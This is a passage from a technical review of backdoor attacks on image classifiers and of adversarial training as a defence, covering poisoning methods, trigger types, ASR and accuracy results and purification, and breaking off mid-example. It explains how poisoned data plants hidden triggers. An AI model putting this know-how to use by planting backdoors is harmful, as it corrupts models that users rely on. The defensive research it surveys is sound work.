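# Adversarial training as a defence against backdoor triggers

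## What is a backdoor, and in what sense is its trigger a shortcut?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model give an answer an attacker chose in advance when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves as its user expects. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where the attacker's chosen answer is usually a single class, called the target label. Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering a small part of the training data so that the model learns the hidden rule during ordinary training. Anyone who collects training images from the web, pays a contractor to train a model or downloads a trained one runs some risk of getting a backdoored model.

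Researchers originally developed adversarial training to make models resist small hostile input changes that an attacker devises after training. From about 2020, several groups used it against backdoors. They search for input changes that act like the unknown trigger, then train the model to stop responding to them. How well this can work depends on what a model learns when it learns a trigger.

### From a poisoned photograph to a wrong answer

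*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes one of the first backdoored networks, a detector of American traffic signs. The attacker copies a photograph of a stop sign from the training set, pastes a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign, changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit" and adds the copy to the training set. The attacker then does the same with other photographs. The share of altered examples in the final set is called the poisoning ratio.

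Training then runs as usual. It adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answers depart from the labels. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split the total loss into two parts:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(\theta, x', y_t)$$

Here x is an image with its label y, x′ is a triggered image and y_t is the label the attacker gave it. The second sum is small only if the network outputs "speed limit" whenever the yellow square is present, so the standard training algorithm installs the backdoor with no change to its code.

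The backdoored network still classifies an unaltered photograph of a stop sign as a stop sign. Its clean accuracy (ACC), the share of trigger-free test inputs that a model classifies correctly, was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. A user who checked only clean accuracy would have accepted the model. When the yellow square was added, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

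Their attacker ran the whole training process, but an attacker can plant a backdoor with much less control. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, published the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the training data of a face-recognition system and could only slip in extra images. About 50 of these, among some 600,000, gave an ASR above 90%. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and found that four succeeded almost every time when 0.5% of the images (250) were poisoned.

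### What triggers look like

The yellow square is a patch trigger. It replaces some pixels and leaves the others alone:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

The mask m has a 1 where the patch sits and a 0 everywhere else, t holds the patch, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A whole-image trigger changes the picture all over. Chen and colleagues blended a second image t, in one experiment a Hello Kitty cartoon and in another random noise, into the first:

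$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$$

When α is small, the addition is hard to see. Setting every entry of the mask to α turns the patch formula into the blending formula, so blending is a special case of the patch formula. Some later triggers fit neither formula because they warp the image slightly or use a new pattern computed for each image, which makes things harder for any defence based on finding a single pattern.

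Eight attacks recur in tests of the defences. The table follows the classification in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers 11,492 attack-defence pairs. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned image carries a false label, as the stop sign did. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct.

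| Attack | Trigger | Reach | Labels | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A fixed patch, such as a small square in a corner | Patch | Dirty | Data |
| Blended | A faint second image mixed into the first | Whole image | Dirty | Data |
| Label-consistent | A patch on target-class images whose own content the attacker has first distorted | Patch | Clean | Data |
| SIG | Faint wave-like stripes (a sinusoidal signal) on target-class images | Whole image | Clean | Data |
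| Low-frequency (LF) | A smooth pattern, optimised to contain no fine detail | Whole image | Dirty | Data |
| SSBA | A hidden message that alters each image's pixels differently | Whole image | Dirty | Data |
| Input-aware | A visible pattern that a second network draws afresh for each image | Patch | Dirty | Data and training |
| WaNet | A slight warp of the image, with nothing added | Whole image | Dirty | Data and training |

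Someone inspecting a dirty-label training set might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. A clean-label attack leaves no such clue because the poisoned images are correctly labelled. But those images already contain features that predict the label, so the model relies less on the trigger. The label-consistent attack therefore degrades the images before adding the trigger. Clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

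The model also learns something less specific than the exact trigger pattern. Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with a patch in one corner and tested them with the patch in another. A patch learned in the top left also worked in the top right, but not in the bottom corners. Chen and colleagues found that ASR rises with α at test time, so an attacker can poison the training data with a faint blend and then attack with a stronger one. This helps defenders a little, since a reconstruction that only resembles the trigger may be close enough to train against.

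### The trigger as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training label easily but is not what the task is about. In a common example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained on cows in pasture fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates shortcuts by origin. Some correlations exist in the world, such as water birds spending more time near water, while others exist only in the dataset, as when one photographer's signature happens to appear on all the water bird images. Deliberate poisoning creates a correlation of the second kind, but on purpose.

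A trigger fits the definition of a shortcut well. In the traffic-sign set, every image with the yellow square has the label the attacker picked, while real signs vary in angle, distance and light. On a poisoned stop sign, the octagon and the square indicate different labels, and the training label always matches the square, so training gives the square enough weight to override the octagon. The octagon keeps its usual influence when no square is present, because classifying the clean examples correctly still depends on it.

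Triggers are easy to learn as well as reliable. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and found that the training loss always fell much faster on triggered examples than on clean ones. In six of the attacks, the loss on triggered examples was close to zero after two passes through the data. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern for most of their attacks. They suggested that it occurs because triggered examples all push the weights towards the same class, so their effects add up, while clean examples push towards many classes.

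BadNets was their exception, because its triggered examples took longer to learn than the clean ones, although the backdoor ended up just as strong. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images during training, which may destroy a tiny patch. That would fit the earlier result, which Li and colleagues got with augmentation switched off. Triggered examples are therefore commonly learned early, but a defence that relies on this can miss BadNets, the simplest attack.

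A more literal version of the shortcut idea, in which the backdoor depends on skip connections (links that let a signal bypass a layer), has weaker support. *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that weakening these connections in a trained backdoored network often reduced ASR faster than clean accuracy. But removing the critical connection entirely reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 14% under BadNets on CIFAR-10. Weakening the connections during training also hardly affected the backdoor, so the trigger is easy to learn with or without them.

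Inside the model, a backdoor trigger may be no different from a natural shortcut. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels alone. Hats in other pictures then pushed the model's answers towards "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated image makes an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", even though nobody planted that trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. For example, if an attacker relabels every photograph taken on a cloudy day, cloudiness becomes the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can tell a trigger from any other feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, while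 defences based on adversarial training rely on the assumption that it is among the input changes they search.

The comparison fails in two ways that matter for defence. First, anyone could think to test a model on photographs of cows on beaches, and a few of these will show whether it relies on grass. Testing on clean photographs can't reveal the yellow square, because it appears in none of them and only the attacker knows to try it. Second, grass does help to identify cows in most pictures, so a model that stops using it may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. A planted trigger carries no information about clean inputs, so in principle a model could stop using it without losing any accuracy on them.

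### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by optimisation, so that a given model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues described such inputs as bugs in honest models, whereas an attacker builds a backdoor into the model. The maker of an adversarial example starts from a trained model and usually computes a separate change for each image. To make a backdoor, an attacker picks the trigger first and then has the model learn it.

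The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They first fix a perturbation set S, the changes δ that the simulated attacker may make. A common choice is every change that moves no pixel by more than a budget ε, which mathematicians call an ℓ∞ ball. Training then solves a min-max problem:

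$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change to each image that most increases the model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model assigns the correct label y even to the changed image.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD begins at a point inside S, often a random one, and repeats one update:

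$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, and every pixel moves by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss. If δ then exceeds the budget, the projection Π brings it back into S. After several rounds, training updates the weights on x + δ instead of x.

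PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor answer. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they treated it as roughly the strongest attack possible using gradients alone. Their best CIFAR-10 model of 2017 kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Any protection from the training extends only to changes inside S. A bright corner patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside an ℓ∞ ball with a small budget.

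### Scoring a defence

A defence should lower ASR and leave ACC unchanged. Guo and colleagues compute ASR on triggered images from every class except the target, because an image already in the target class would count as a success even without a backdoor. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses the same two scores for language models, with an output specified by the attacker in place of the target class.

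A model with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered inputs. Recovered accuracy (R-ACC) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive their true label. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calls it recovery accuracy, and Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy, a name that elsewhere usually means accuracy on adversarial examples. Suppose that after a defence, 5 of 100 triggered images still receive the target label and 80 receive their true labels. ASR is then 5%, R-ACC is 80%, and the other 15 images have been given other wrong labels. The two scores add up to at most 100%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the shortfall from 100% grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 with ten to Tiny ImageNet with 200.

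### The defender's two situations

Some defenders receive a model that is already trained. If a contractor trained it, the attacker may have controlled every step of training, which the input-aware and WaNet attacks require in their original form. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setting, in which the defender has the backdoored model and a small set of clean examples, too few to train a new model, and does not know the trigger or the target label. Repairing the model in this setting is called purification.

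Further training on clean examples does not reliably remove a backdoor. Yang and colleagues retrained every layer of a BadNets model with clean data equal to 10% of the benign samples. The attack success rate went from 97.0% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10, but from 95.4% to 22.1% on a set of German traffic signs. Clean examples contain no trigger, so training on them does not directly penalise the model's response to it. Adversarial training can supply examples that do, if its search finds something close enough to the trigger.

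Other defenders train the model themselves, but on data that an attacker may have altered. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the defender controls the whole training process but does not know which examples the attacker altered or how many. The defender aims to produce a model as good as one trained only on clean data. In this setting, adversarial training uses examples that pair the trigger with the wrong label, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that this can leave the model more vulnerable to the backdoor.

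## Does ordinary adversarial training weaken backdoors or strengthen them?

In 2020 Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training made backdoors work better. They trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one ordinarily and one adversarially, and the backdoor was more effective in the adversarially trained network on all three datasets they tried. Adversarial training might have been expected to give some protection, because it makes a model keep its answer when its input changes slightly, and adding a trigger is a change to the input.

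Their clean-label attack was deliberately weak. They pasted a small patch into the bottom-right corner of some target-class images. They left out the label-consistent attack's step of distorting the images first, because it could have interfered with the adversarial training they wanted to study. The patch covered 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 21×21 pixels on ImageNet. The nominal poisoning ratio was 5%, which is half of the target class on CIFAR-10, since it has ten equal classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, half of the target class is only about 0.05% of the images.

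The adversarial training used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, the budget was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Training | ACC | Accuracy on adversarial examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
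| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The ImageNet rows are the most striking because the attack had practically failed there under ordinary training. Adversarial training also made smaller and rarer triggers more effective. On CIFAR-10, ASR rose from 31.1% to 69.8% with a one-pixel patch, and from 15.2% to 88.9% with 1% of the images poisoned.

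In a supplement to the paper, Weng and colleagues changed the number of PGD steps, measured the budget with a different norm and doubled the width of the networks. Adversarial training raised ASR in every case. It also raised ASR when they replaced PGD with a faster, single-step attack, though the increase was smaller (from 64.1% to 83.7% on CIFAR-10). The main paper reports a similar result for interval bound propagation, a training method that makes it possible to prove mathematically that small input changes cannot alter some of the model's answers. With this method, ASR on MNIST rose from 36.3% to 92.4%.

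### Why a robust model might rely on the trigger

To find the cause, Weng and colleagues compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a model's prediction. The adversarially trained ImageNet network's maps matched humanly recognisable shapes more closely than the ordinary network's did. This fits earlier work that distinguishes robust from non-robust features. A non-robust feature predicts the label well, but a small adversarial change can reverse it. A robust feature, such as the outline of an animal, survives small changes. Since PGD attacks the non-robust features throughout training, the model comes to rely more on the robust ones.

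A patch trigger is a robust feature in this sense, because a simulated attacker who can shift each colour value by at most 8 levels cannot erase a high-contrast square.

Clean labels give a further reason to expect the effect. The patch normally has to compete with the genuine features of the target class. Adversarial training makes some of those features unreliable and leaves the patch untouched, which is part of what a label-consistent attacker tries to achieve.

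Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that some triggers are robust to adversarial perturbation and others are not. They took CIFAR-10 models that had learned a backdoor through ordinary training and attacked the training images with a budget of only 2/255. Most clean images lost their correct label. Most images with a fixed patch kept the target label, but images with Blended or WaNet triggers lost it about as easily as clean images lost theirs.

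Two of the 2020 results fit the explanation less well. One involves a trigger that sets the blue channel to zero in a small region. Weng and colleagues class this as a non-robust feature because it is a fine pixel-level detail that people barely notice, yet adversarial training raised its ASR from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet. The classification may be the problem, since what counts as robust in adversarial training depends on whether the simulated attacker can remove the trigger, not on whether people notice it. Setting a blue value of 200 to zero changes it by 200 levels, far more than an attacker with a budget of 8 can undo.

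The other awkward result involves feature denoising layers, which are added to the network to filter out adversarial noise. Without adversarial training, these layers gave the CIFAR-10 network no robustness to adversarial examples, but ASR still rose from 64.1% to 99.6%. On MNIST the same layers lowered ASR. A rise in ASR therefore does not always come from a gain in robustness, and the "trade-off" in the paper's title is a somewhat stronger claim than the experiments support. The editor who summed up the reviews when NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper had a similar doubt. In the editor's narrower reading, robust models more often pick up a trigger that always appears with the same class because they rely on different features from ordinary models.

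### Harder to find in the data, easier to remove from the model

Some defences look for poisoned images before the final training run by inspecting how a preliminary network responds to them. Weng and colleagues tested two of these, and both performed poorly when the poison was clean-label and the network was adversarially trained. Of the CIFAR-10 images that one method removed, 50.1% were poisoned. Half of the target class was poisoned, so removing images from it at random would have worked about as well. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, 10.6% of the images removed were poisoned, compared with 10% expected by chance.

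Repair after training worked better on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model and then retrains the model to ignore it. With a complex watermark as the trigger, Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the rate fell from 96.3% to 39.8% and from 49.7% to 4.0%, respectively. The watermark reconstructed from the adversarially trained network also looked more like the original.

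However, both comparisons used a dirty-label attack on the ordinary networks and a clean-label attack on the adversarially trained ones. A model that relies on robust features may well reveal its trigger more readily, but these experiments do not separate that effect from the effect of the labels.

### The kind of perturbation matters

Weng and colleagues had trained against changes to pixel values and mostly tested small, localised triggers. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked whether the result depended on those choices. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks against four kinds of perturbation, each at several budgets, on data poisoned with BadNets, the label-consistent attack, Blended or WaNet. Their BadNets attack used clean labels and added a 3×3 checkerboard to 0.5% of the training images.

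They first reproduced the earlier finding with ℓ∞ training. ASR for BadNets rose with the perturbation budget and was 100% at 12/255, where ACC had already dropped to about 80%. At 16/255, ASR fell to nearly zero, but ACC was only about 70%. An undefended network reached almost 95% ACC, so few users would accept this as a defence.

Spatial adversarial training worked far better on the same attack. It moves pixels to slightly different places instead of changing their values. Let w be a flow field, a list that gives each pixel a displacement, let γ be the field that leaves every pixel where it is, and let T(x, w) be the warped image. The inner problem is then:

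$$w^{*}=\arg\max_{\|w-\gamma\|_\infty\le\epsilon_s} L(\theta,\,T(x,w),\,y)$$

The budget ε_s limits how far the warp can differ from γ. At a budget of 0.025, the network had an accuracy of 84.21% and an attack success rate of 3.03%.

Gao and colleagues conjecture that the warp distorts the checkerboard so much that the network cannot use it. If so, the simulated attacker can make the checkerboard unusable by moving pixels, which it could not do by dimming them. The patch would then often be scrambled in poisoned training images, so it would no longer be a reliable sign of the label, and the network would have to use the rest of the picture.

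Spatial training failed against Blended, leaving ASR at about 80% in one of their comparisons, probably because a faint Hello Kitty spread over the whole picture remains recognisable after a slight warp. ℓ∞ training worked better. With a budget of 4/255, it reduced ASR from 98.47% to 4.56%, with an ACC of 87.17%. Every kind of adversarial training they tried worked against WaNet, whose trigger is itself a slight warp.

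Gao and colleagues' 2023 journal version added two attacks, and both followed the pattern. Spatial training worked against the Trojan attack, which uses a patch computed from the network's own neurons. Defending against the SIG attack, which uses sinusoidal stripes, required an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255, at which ACC was about 78%. Tests on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes of ImageNet showed the same pattern.

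The journal version also tested spatial training at different budgets. Small budgets of 0.025 or 0.05 were enough to stop clean-label BadNets. Stopping dirty-label BadNets required 0.075, and even that failed when 10% of the training images carried the patch. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker would rarely control so much of the data. That is plausible for images collected from the web, but less so if a single supplier provides the whole dataset.

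### How large must the budget be?

Adversarial training should make a backdoor attack ineffective once the training budget exceeds the size of the trigger. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, a paper on a related form of poisoning, attributes this condition to Gao and colleagues.

Suppose the trigger adds a change δ to an image x, and the model gives the same answer for every change to x no larger than ε. If δ is no larger than ε, adding the trigger cannot switch the answer to the target label, so the backdoor does not work. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) makes the same argument by contradiction.

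The condition takes effect through the inner search during training. The search may add the trigger to a clean stop sign, which the network must still classify as "stop". It may also remove the trigger from a poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit", so that the network must classify a plain stop sign as "speed limit". These requirements conflict, and because clean examples greatly outnumber poisoned ones, a network that ignores the trigger has the lower total loss.

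The argument assumes that training makes the model robust to every perturbation within the budget. Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for instance, resisted PGD on only 48.9% of test images. For the other images, the argument provides no guarantee, even against a small trigger.

A budget above the trigger's size is sufficient if the model becomes truly robust, but it is also more than practice requires. Blending with α = 0.1 can change a pixel by up to 25 levels, yet a budget of 4 levels was enough to suppress Blended. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues raised α and trained with a budget of 8 levels. The backdoor almost disappeared for values of α up to 0.15, where a pixel can change by 38 levels, and ASR was still much lower at 0.2.

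A likely reason is that the simulated attacker only has to make the trigger less predictive of the label than the rest of the image. A perturbation of 4/255 is at least a sixth of what Blended adds to any pixel at α = 0.1, and the attacker can subtract it from every pixel at once. In a checkerboard, a perturbation of 8/255 is about 3% of the range between black and white. This would explain why patches survive at 8/255 and 12/255, but not the sudden fall at 16/255, which is still only 6% of that range.

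Defending against other kinds of poisoning can require a training budget larger than the change the attacker made. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* studies attackers who plant no trigger but want the trained model to be easy to fool with adversarial examples. They strengthen brittle features already in the training images. In a simplified model, each brittle feature points towards the correct label with average strength η, and the attacker raises this to η + ε. A training budget of ε only cancels the attacker's addition, leaving the feature at strength η, so the model still uses it. The budget must reach η + ε to make the feature useless.

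On CIFAR-10, the attacker's changes were no larger than 8/255. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 produced a model with 35.44% accuracy under a strong suite of attacks, compared with 46.99% for a model trained on clean data. Raising the budget to 14/255 increased accuracy to 48.63%. At least against this attack, a budget that matches the expected size of the poison can therefore be too small.

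For some triggers, measuring the size of the change in pixel values is of little use to a defender. A warp that shifts a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the values there by the full range, although the picture looks the same. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* notes that for spatial triggers such as WaNet, it is not always possible to set a distance within which the change counts as small.

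### Random noise as a control

Adversarial training is slow because each update requires extra passes through the network to compute the perturbations. If random perturbations of the same kind also removed backdoors, this computation would be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues therefore trained networks on randomly perturbed images and compared them with adversarially trained networks of similar clean accuracy.

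Random warps gave an ASR of 44.98% for BadNets at an ACC of 83.68%, compared with 3.03% for spatial adversarial training at about the same ACC. Gaussian noise gave an ASR of 56.86% for Blended at an ACC of 86.92%, compared with 4.56% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. Searching for adversarial perturbations evidently contributes a great deal to the protection. But part of the protection comes from spoiling the trigger during training, since stronger random warps alone lowered the ASR of BadNets to 9.89% at an ACC of 80.49%.

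In the journal version, Gao and colleagues made use of this by mixing each adversarial perturbation with a random one. With a weight of 0.9 on the adversarial part, ACC rose by one or two percentage points and ASR hardly changed. With a weight of 0.6, the mixture no longer removed the backdoor in most cases. They also tried mixup and cutmix, which train a network on blends or collages of two images. These weakened clean-label BadNets but did much less against the dirty-label version.

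### Combining the perturbations

A defender does not know whether the trigger is a patch or covers the whole image. Composite adversarial training, which Gao and colleagues proposed for this reason, applies both kinds of perturbation in turn. It first finds the worst permitted warp, giving x′ = T(x, w*), and then searches for the worst small change to the pixel values of the warped image:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_l} L(\theta,\,x'+\delta,\,y),\qquad x''=x'+\delta^{*}$$

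The network trains on x″ with the label that came with x, even if that label is wrong. The procedure does not identify poisoned images or require trusted clean data.

The perturbation budgets in the preprint were small, at 0.025 for the warp and 2/255 for the pixel values. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no attack stayed above 6%. Average accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate fell from 97.85% to 5.46%, but accuracy fell from about 76% to about 56%. One Blended attack with a random pattern still succeeded on 22.88% of CIFAR-100 images.

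Both parts of the combination were necessary. When Gao and colleagues replaced the warp with a perturbation based on a measure of visual similarity, the combination no longer stopped BadNets or the label-consistent attack.

The journal version used larger budgets on CIFAR-10, 0.05 and 4/255, together with the random mixture. Most attack success rates (ASRs) fell below 10%, but the ASR for sinusoidal stripes did not. When BadNets poisoned 5% or 10% of the data, composite training reduced ASR considerably but did not eliminate the backdoor.

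Gao and colleagues also found composite training more reliable than several rival defences, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. In their CIFAR-10 tests, BadNets still had an ASR of 94.28% against Anti-Backdoor Learning. Zhao and Wressnegger later tested the same defence against BadNets and measured an ASR of 0.37%. Their poisoning ratio was 10%, compared with 1% in the earlier test, and Gao and colleagues had changed one of the defence's settings.

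They also tried an attacker who knows about the adversarial training. This attacker makes small, optimised changes to the training images so that the finished network will respond to a patch that never appeared in training. Against ℓ∞ training at 8/255, the attack success rate stayed below 3%. But the attack reached at most 48.68% against an undefended network, so this failure is weak evidence about what a more capable attacker could do.

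### When fast adversarial training produces its own triggers

PGD takes a lot of computation, so many practitioners prefer fast adversarial training, which computes each perturbation in a single gradient step. This method has a known failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes very accurate on the single-step examples it trains on but loses its resistance to every other attack within a few passes through the data. In one CIFAR-10 run reported in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the final network correctly classified 80.80% of clean images and 76.62% of single-step adversarial examples, but its accuracy against ten-step PGD was zero.

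They argue that the network has learned something like a backdoor. Training uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. The network can then lower its loss by predicting the label from the perturbation instead of from the picture. In this account, the perturbations for each class share a component that acts as a trigger for that class, even though nobody has poisoned the data.

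To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that pushed new perturbations away from it. Catastrophic overfitting did not occur, and the final network had 33.99% accuracy against ten-step PGD and 73.34% on clean images. Methods borrowed from backdoor repair also helped. One pass of ordinary training on clean images returned an overfitted network to normal, though they warn that the overfitting tends to return as fast training continues. A penalty on weights that deviate strongly from their layer's average had a more lasting effect.

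The likeness to a backdoor is only partial, because an ordinary backdoor has a single trigger that leads to one wrong label, while here each class has its own trigger that leads to the correct label. Zhao and colleagues also report that after overfitting, the perturbations of different classes overlap almost completely, which would be unexpected if the class triggers were strong. They argue that the class-specific part is only a small portion of each perturbation. Their experiment with the extra loss term supports the claim that this part matters, but the term also makes the perturbations more varied, which alone might prevent the failure.

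This failure does not explain the rise in ASR that Weng and colleagues found, because their main experiments used PGD with five or ten steps. According to Zhao and colleagues, multi-step training avoids the problem because it explores a wider range of directions. But switching to single-step perturbations to reduce the computation a backdoor defence needs could introduce a new shortcut while removing the attacker's.

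### Which results are compatible

Differences in the trigger, the perturbation and the poisoning ratio explain most of the disagreement. All the tests in this table use CIFAR-10.

| Test | Trigger | Labels | Poisoned | Perturbation and budget | ACC | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Patch | Clean | 5% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| Weng and colleagues, supplement | Patch | Clean | 5% | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 62.8% | 100% |
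| Gao and colleagues | Patch | Clean | 0.5% | ℓ∞, 12/255 | About 80% | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | Patch | Clean | 0.5% | ℓ∞, 16/255 | About 70% | Near 0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Blended | Dirty | 5% | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Patch | Dirty | 10% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 83.7% | 100% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Blended | Dirty | 10% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 3.4% |

The two rows from Zhao and Wressnegger are especially useful because they show both outcomes under the same training procedure, across three datasets. After training, the ASR of Blended, SSBA and WaNet was never above 14%. For BadNets, Trojan, the label-consistent attack and the input-aware attack, it was at least 97% in eleven of twelve tests and 69.6% in the other. So ℓ∞ training at the usual budgets suppresses faint whole-image triggers but leaves visible patches effective, as both earlier groups found for the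 triggers they tested.

Whether adversarial training strengthens a backdoor or merely fails to remove it depends on how well the attack worked under ordinary training. The large increases in ASR come from clean-label attacks that had been weak. A dirty-label patch typically has an ASR near 100% already, so adversarial training can't raise it much. The 2020 warning is therefore most relevant to a defender who thinks an attack is too weak to matter and then trains adversarially for some other reason.

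*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports a result that seems to directly contradict the others. At four poisoning levels, starting from 5%, a patch fooled an ordinarily trained classifier every time, but PGD training lowered the patch's success rate to between 0% and 5%. The budget condition could reconcile this with the other results if the patch was faint enough to lie within the training budget. The errors fit that explanation. As the poisoning increased, the adversarially trained model's error on its training data rose to 33%, while its error on clean test data never exceeded 6%, as one would expect if the model had failed to learn the poisoned labels but had learned everything else.

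*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for natural backdoors, which are small patterns that happen to push many images towards one class in a model nobody has poisoned. In ImageNet models with light adversarial training, the search still found patches with an ASR above 70%. At the largest budget, a working patch had to be so big that it no longer counted as a backdoor, but ACC was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal model. These results do not conflict with the increases Weng and colleagues saw, because the training data here had no poisoned images to make a patch a reliable guide to the label.

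The results at 16/255 are harder to reconcile. Gao and colleagues write that the earlier study overlooked the effect of the budget, but the supplement by Weng and colleagues includes a test at 16/255, in which ASR was 100%. The poisoning ratio may explain the difference, since Weng and colleagues poisoned half of the target class and Gao and colleagues only a twentieth. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training at 8/255 works better against patches when fewer images carry them. But none of the three groups reports a test at 16/255 with both ratios, and the networks and patches differed too, so this explanation remains a guess. The question matters little to a defender, because adversarial training at 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 24 to 27 percentage points in both studies.

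## How can attacking a backdoored model make it stop using the trigger?

The adversarial training described so far keeps every label in the training set, including the attacker's false ones. A defender who has a finished backdoored model and a few clean images can instead use the same kind of attack to find image changes that affect the model in the same way as the unknown trigger. The defender then trains the model to give the changed images their correct labels.

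The method depends on the attack finding something that resembles the trigger. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) reported that attacks do this for several common backdoors, and based a repair method, adversarial fine-tuning (AFT), on this result. Later experiments agree with it for some networks and contradict it for others.

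### An example with two features

Suppose a model uses two numbers to decide whether an image belongs to the target class. The first measures how much the image really looks like the target class, and the second measures how much of the trigger it contains. The model multiplies them by the weights w = (1, 4), where the weight of 4 on the trigger is the backdoor, and adds the results. If the sum is positive, the model assigns the image to the target class.

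A clean image of another class might be x = (−1, 0). Its score is −1, so the model correctly rejects the target class. Adding the trigger changes the image to (−1, 1) and raises the score to 3, so the model predicts the attacker's target class.

The defender does not know that the second number measures a trigger. An attack that may move the clean image a distance of 0.5 in any direction raises the score fastest by moving along w:

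$$x' = (-1,0) + 0.5\,\frac{(1,4)}{\sqrt{17}} \approx (-0.88,\ 0.49)$$

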